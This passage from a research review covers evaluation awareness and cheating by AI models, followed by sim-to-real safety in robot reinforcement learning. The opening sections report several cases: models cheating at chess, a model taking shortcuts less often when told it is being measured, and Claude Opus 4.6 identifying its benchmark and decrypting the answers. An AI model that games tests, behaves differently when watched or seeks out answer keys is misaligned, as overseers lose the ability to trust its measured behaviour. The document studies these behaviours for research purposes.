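Differences this large are probably real for these tasks, and they show that a capable model doesn't have to cheat often. Astra could still cheat in more than 0.8 percent of chess games, because an average over 25 scenarios can easily miss a case where cheating is common. When Hoang tested an earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, a single ambiguous phrase raised the cheating rate from about one game in ten to every game, though the difference in versions means the two results can't be compared directly.

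### Does a model behave better when it knows about the test?

A low cheating rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into taking a shortcut, which it did in 34 percent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57 to 53 percent.

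This resembles the robot that avoids the yellow tile only when the supervisor is present, but a line about measuring behaviour also implies that how the model does the task matters, so it may have worked like Hoang's clearer wording. Trying a line about a test of something else, such as speed, would help distinguish these explanations. peralice calls the findings very tentative because they come from a few days' work, and the comparison used only one environment. Fable 5.2 still cheated on a public programming task with an unintended flaw.

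Anthropic's own tests also suggest that awareness of being tested is common. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43 percent of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test in a way that influenced a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic did not report whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

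Awareness of being tested can also lead to more cheating. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6, while searching the web for obscure facts, worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. Although a model may behave more honestly when it recognizes a test of its honesty, recognizing a test of its ability may lead it to look for the answer key. Researchers therefore can't assume that the true cheating rate is higher than the measured one.

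## Which findings carry over to real machines?

Experiments on robots support some of the findings about safety limits but provide very little evidence about reward hacking. A policy that stays within a safety limit in a simulator may violate that limit on a real robot. The methods that have worked best on robots either allow for the simulator's errors or check each movement as it happens.

### What a game provides and a machine does not

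In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) list nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators. The table compares conditions in a typical game with those they describe for systems such as robots, cooling plants and self-driving cars.

| In a game | On a machine |
|---|---|
| The agent can play as often as it likes | There may be only one machine, and it is slow or expensive to run |
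| A reset undoes every mistake | Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings |
| The agent can explore in one copy and be tested in another | All the data comes from the working system, so the agent has to behave well while it learns |
| The program knows the exact state | Nobody can observe the wear on a motor or the build-up in a pipe |
| The rules stay the same | A pump loses efficiency, and two similar robots behave differently |
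| Actions take effect at once | Sensors, motors and rewards can all have delays |
| A program records every violation | Operators may never have written their safety limits down |

Some real machines take one action an hour, or one every few months. At one action an hour, the million steps that Leike and colleagues used for each gridworld agent would take 114 years.

Engineers replacing an existing controller often have records of its behaviour, and an agent can learn from these before it controls the machine. But a good controller rarely breaks a safety limit, so its records contain few examples of what to avoid. A simulator could supply more examples, but Dulac-Arnold and colleagues considered some systems, including data-centre cooling plants, too complex to model properly.

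A follow-up paper, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), describes simulated control tasks that include such obstacles, among them delays and noisy sensors. Researchers can use these tasks to study each obstacle separately, but an agent that copes with the simulated obstacles has still not been tested on real ones.

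### A bridge that moves by one cell

One of Leike and colleagues' grids is probably the smallest possible model of the gap between a simulator and a real machine. The agent has to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. After a million training steps, the bridge moves up or down by one cell, and the agent has to cross it without further training.

In this test, Rainbow's average return was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Both are below −50, the lowest score an agent can get if it reaches the goal within the 100-step limit. In some episodes the agent ran straight at the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall until time ran out. The agents could see the whole board, including the bridge's new position. But the bridge had never moved during training, so they could learn a fixed route without using its position.

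Leike and colleagues suggest that the agent could pass the test either by watching for the lava and reacting to it, or by taking the route that stays furthest from the lava on the training board. The cautious route also helps when something changes too quickly for the sensors to register.

The agents were deliberately not trained with the bridge in many different places, because the test board would then have been much like the training boards. Engineers who want a working robot have no reason to limit training this way, and most do vary the training conditions.

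### Training in many simulators at once

Engineers usually avoid unsafe exploration on a machine by letting the agent make its mistakes in a simulator. To prepare the agent for differences between the simulator and the machine, they use domain randomization, which varies the simulated physics, such as the friction of the floor or the strength of the motors. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the standard tool for moving a policy from simulation to reality, and cites uses from legged robots to the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion reactor.

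Training across many simulated conditions has a weakness when the policy has to keep to a cost budget, because the training program averages the cost over all the conditions. For example, a robot with costs of 5, 10, 15 and 60 on four simulated floors has an average cost of 22.5, which meets a budget of 25. If the real floor is like the fourth one, the robot's cost will be 60, which is over the budget.

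As and colleagues proved a limit on how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + γL / (1 − γ) × D

Costs are discounted by γ. D is the average distance between the next state in the simulator and the next state on the machine, and L is the most that future cost can change per unit of that distance. With γ = 0.99, L = 2 and D = 0.05, the last term is 9.9, so the policy would have to keep its simulated cost to about 15 to be sure of meeting a budget of 25 on the machine.

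Nobody can measure D without using the machine, so SPiDR estimates it from disagreement between simulators. At every step, it passes the same state and action to several copies of the simulator with different physics, and adds a penalty to the cost:

penalized cost = cost + λ × variance of the predicted next states

Suppose four copies predict that a slow turn will leave a car 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 metres from a wall, a variance of 0.005. For a fast turn they predict 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 metres, a variance of 0.31. If λ is 1 and the penalty for a collision is 1, the fast turn receives almost a third of the collision penalty even when no simulated car hits the wall. The agent therefore learns to avoid manoeuvres whose outcome depends heavily on the physics.

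### SPiDR on a race car and a four-legged robot

As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, then tested them in five trials on a remote-controlled race car and ten on a Unitree Go1, a dog-sized four-legged robot. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn, and it incurred a cost whenever a joint entered the outer quarter of its range, where the legs might hit each other.

On both machines, SPiDR kept the cost within its limit. Plain domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the hardware. The same thing happened on the Go1 when the researchers replaced the learning algorithm with PPO, so the failure was not specific to one algorithm.

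Caution did not reduce performance much. On the Go1, both methods earned somewhat less reward than in simulation, and the drop was similar for each. The race car did better with SPiDR, because the policies trained with plain domain randomization drove too fast and overshot the target. A rival method, RAMU, completed only 12 percent of its trials on the Go1 and fell in the rest, but As and colleagues point out that it was trained with a single set of physics.

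Varying the physics more widely may not solve the problem. In the simulated version of the race car task, As and colleagues widened a throttle setting's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but domain randomization still led to violations in a more realistic simulator.

These are among the clearest results on safety limits from real robots, but they only partly test whether a policy is safe the first time it runs on one. To choose λ, As and colleagues start with a high value and lower it on the robot until the cost is close to the budget. The first run is safe if the initial value is high enough, but later policies benefit from what the researchers saw in earlier runs. The measured harm was also mild, since a joint in the outer quarter of its range has not yet hit anything.

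### When mass and friction change

Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025), in *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prepare an agent for unfamiliar physics by disturbing its actions. First they train a guide, which learns to move around safely without any task. It gets a bonus for distance covered, because otherwise it could satisfy the limit by doing nothing. In one version, the action that takes effect during training is

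(1 − α) × the guide's action + α × random noise

They then tested the guides with 64 combinations of mass and friction, with each value between 0.5 and 1.5 times the original. The table shows the average cost for the worst combination. The whole experiment took place in Safety-Gymnasium.

| Noise (α) | One hazard, limit 5 | Five hazards, limit 8 | Eight hazards and eight vases, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
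| 0 | 805.1 | 862.6 | 536.9 |
| 0.12 | 873.5 | 842.8 | 89.7 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 91.3 | 286.2 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 95.7 | 859.0 |

Noise made a very large difference in some cases, but no guide kept to its limit under the worst physics except in the simplest layout. More noise did not always help, and Zubia and colleagues warn against comparing noise levels because they trained only one batch of guides.

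The guide is meant to protect a second agent, the student, while it learns a real task. The student acts until something unsafe happens, and the guide then takes control for the rest of the episode. With a robust guide, a student controlling a robot with 50 percent more mass and half the friction stayed within its safety limit almost from the start. But another guide that was safe when acting alone protected a student very poorly under some conditions. The switching rule would also be a concern on a real machine, because the guide takes over only after the first violation.

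### Checking each movement on the robot

A safety limit learned in training may be less reliable on a real machine, but a shield can enforce it there directly. *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues, 2026) presents a shield for continuous movements. Hundreds of times a second, the shield takes the policy's chosen command and finds the closest one that keeps every joint within its position, speed and torque limits and prevents parts of the robot from hitting each other.

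To keep a joint below its maximum speed, the shield limits its acceleration:

acceleration ≤ k × (maximum speed − current speed)

With k = 10 per second and a maximum speed of 2 radians per second, a joint moving at 1.5 may accelerate by at most 5 radians per second squared. The permitted acceleration falls to zero as the joint approaches the maximum speed. If the joint accelerates by up to 3 more than the model predicts, its speed can settle as high as 2 + 3/10 = 2.3. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as the model gets worse. This is an advantage over the grid shield from Alshiekh and colleagues, which blocks nothing after an event its model excludes.

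The researchers tested the shield on a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. Its walking policy had already been trained to stay within limits on joint position and torque, since violations could end the episode early and cut off its reward. They tried two versions of the shield, one that keeps the torque close to the policy's output and one that does the same for the resulting acceleration. The table shows violations per second, summed over all joints.

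| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 3.14 | 10.04 |
| With shield, torque version | 0 | 0.80 |
| With shield, acceleration version | 0 | 1.32 |

Without the shield, the robot broke its limits more than three times as often as in simulation. Most of these violations involved torque, which the policy had been trained to limit. The shield eliminated the torque violations, and all the remaining ones involved joint speed. The acceleration version of the shield increased the speed violations from 1.05 to 1.32 per second.

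The mass in the robot's official model was off by more than 8 kilograms, over a tenth of the robot's weight. The team corrected most of this by hand and had the program estimate the remaining errors during the run. Each run lasted only about a minute, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a fall from roughly 600 violations to about 50 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The shield does not stop the robot from falling over. For safety, the team ran these tests only in simulation, with 200 trials per controller. When they commanded the robot to walk fast, the policy alone lasted a median of 2.59 seconds before it broke a limit. With the shield, the robot lasted about 3 seconds and broke no limits, but every trial ended in a fall. On uneven ground, sometimes no command satisfied all the limits, and the robot had to switch to a simpler controller without the guarantee.

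The result was clearer in an easier task, where a Kinova robot arm started from a position it had not encountered in training. The policy alone pushed a joint past its limit, which triggered an automatic shutdown, but adding the shield kept the arm within its limits.

### Limiting the chance of an accident

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses an ordinary limit on average cost to cap the probability of any violation in an episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and the average cost per episode is at most 0.05, at most 5 percent of episodes can contain an unsafe step, because every such episode adds at least 1 to the total. A budget of 25, as in Safety Gym and CRAX, is too high to limit this probability.

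The rule is stricter than it needs to be. A robot that is unsafe for 100 steps in one episode out of a thousand has an average cost of 0.1 and fails the test, although 99.9 percent of its episodes are safe. But directly limiting the probability of an unsafe episode tended to stall learning, probably because the signal was too sparse.

Their algorithm also ensures that, with exact estimates, each update uses up at most a fixed fraction of the remaining safety margin. If the fraction is 10 percent and the policy is 5 points below its limit, the next update can bring it at most half a point closer. A policy that starts above the limit moves towards it at the same rate.

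In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to squat without sinking too low and to crawl without rising too high, while ordinary PPO broke the height limits. On the squatting task, the algorithm was safer and performed better than CPO, and it was safer than the Lagrangian method at about the same performance. PPO with a penalty did just as well when the researchers found the right penalty weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task.

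The team then ran the policies, without further training, on a real G1 and a small Crazyflie drone. The drone flew between targets, avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These runs show that the policies can work on hardware, but the paper's main text gives violation rates only for simulated training. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments did not meet some of the theorem's assumptions, including the number of trial runs it requires for each update.

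### Learning on the machine itself

In all these hardware experiments, the policy learned in a simulator. Learning on the machine itself is harder, because mistakes made in training happen on the real hardware. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) describes an early attempt with a walking robot. Every episode in its formulation begins from a starting state, as in a game, but a robot that has fallen over has to get up or wait for someone to lift it before the next episode can begin.

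More recent work usually starts from a policy that already works. Wendl and colleagues' race car, for example, had a cautious policy to fall back on. Another example is ATACOM, a safety layer that converts each action into one that respects known limits. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025 ATACOM allowed a real robot to improve an existing air hockey policy by practising on the table.

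Their own study, from July 2026, ran only in simulation. It addresses a problem with ATACOM near the edge of the safe area. When a robot arm holds its mallet close to the edge of the table, the original method weakens every movement towards or away from the edge, so the arm has trouble getting back to the middle. The new version weakens a movement only if it would bring the arm closer to a limit.

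Over 15 random seeds, the new version learned faster than the original on simulated air hockey and on a task where a drone follows a moving target. Violations stayed close to zero, with slightly more at the beginning, when the agent moved more freely. In the most realistic task, with a simulated KUKA arm, the faster movements may also have caused small violations because the safety layer's model leaves out the motors' torque. That inaccuracy could matter more on a real arm. Magliano and colleagues leave learning from scratch on the real table to future work.

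### Reward hacking in physical control

In two of the air hockey and drone tasks, an agent that didn't have to obey the safety limits outscored the safe agent by breaking them. Its reward measured only task success, so it had no incentive to protect the equipment. On a real machine, this strategy might earn no reward, as when the Kinova arm shut itself down.

Designers often respond by adding terms to the reward. As a baseline for their own method, Mestres and colleagues gave PPO penalties for flying the drone too close to an obstacle, for being on course to do so within half a second, and for crashing. The agent still gave up safety for a higher return, and larger penalties made training unstable. Fixed penalties had caused similar problems in HASARD and in work by Achiam and colleagues.

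Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that the reward for a real system usually combines several aims, such as reaching a target quickly and saving energy. They recommend reporting the reward for each aim separately. Otherwise, a rising total could hide a policy that saves time by wasting energy. In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulator, average speed similarly hid the cars stuck on the ramp.

Exploits of a simulator's physics, by contrast, should stop working on the real machine, like the vanishing fireballs in the imitation of Doom. SPiDR's penalty discourages such exploits only when the copies of the simulator predict different outcomes for them. If every copy contains the same bug, they all predict the same outcome and the penalty is zero. The proof by As and colleagues excludes this case by assuming that the predictions differ by some minimum amount.

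A machine can also behave well only when it is being tested. Leike and colleagues cite diesel cars that behaved differently when they detected an emissions test. This is the same problem as in the absent-supervisor grid, except that manufacturers designed the behavior into the cars, rather than an agent learning it by trial and error.

None of the hardware experiments described here measured whether a robot had learned to hack its reward. The best evidence about physical control still comes from simulations, including the traffic and glucose results. How often real robots hack their rewards, and whether the remedies would work on them, remains unknown.

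### Which findings hold on hardware?

The table sorts the main findings by the strongest evidence for them.

| Evidence | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on hardware | A policy can meet its safety limit in varied simulators and break it on the robot | As and colleagues |
| Shown on hardware | Penalizing disagreement between simulators kept a race car and a four-legged robot within their limits | As and colleagues |
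| Shown on hardware | A shield greatly reduced a humanoid's violations | Muraccioli and colleagues |
| Shown on hardware | With a cautious policy to fall back on, a race car kept its average cost within budget while learning | Wendl and colleagues |
| Shown only in simulation | Noise in training can keep a guide safe when mass and friction change | Zubia and colleagues |
| Shown only in simulation | Restricting only the movements towards a limit speeds up learning | Magliano and colleagues |
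| Shown only in simulation | The Lagrangian method keeps to an average limit more reliably than most rivals | Tomilin and colleagues |
| Shown only in simulation | A rover can explore real Martian terrain data without entering a crater it can't leave | Turchetta and colleagues |
| Shown only in simulation | More capable agents can exploit faulty rewards in traffic and glucose control | Pan and colleagues |
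| Contradicted | A shield with no violations in simulation will have none on the robot | Muraccioli and colleagues |
| Contradicted, in simulation | A guide that is safe by itself will also protect a student | Zubia and colleagues |
| Untested | The new version of ATACOM can learn air hockey from scratch on a real table | Magliano and colleagues |
| Untested | Staying close to a trusted policy prevents reward hacking on a physical machine | Laidlaw and colleagues, who tested it in simulators |
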